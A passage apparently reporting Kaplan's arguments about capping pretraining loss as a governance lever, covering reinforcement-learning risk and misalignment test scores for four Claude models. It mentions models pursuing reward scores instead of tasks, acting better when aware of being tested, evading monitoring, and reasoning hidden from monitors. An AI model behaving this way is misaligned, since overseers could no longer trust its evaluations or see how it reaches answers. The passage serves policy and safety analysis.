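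Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by letting it rise. Lowering a model's score for overall ability costs the company more, because it has to sell a worse product or misreport its results, and Kaplan thinks auditors would catch misreporting more easily. He would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model, including its overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

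A limit could also blur what counts as pretraining. Companies might use smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, or move some ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage. The reported loss would then describe a model that was only partly trained. Kaplan also considers heavier use of reinforcement learning riskier, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task.

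His evidence for the added risk comes from four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the models scored, from smallest base model to largest, 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary. The largest model, Fable 5.2, also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. But if better base models can do more without writing out their reasoning, as draganover's evidence suggests, people who monitor that reasoning will see less of how the models reach their answers.
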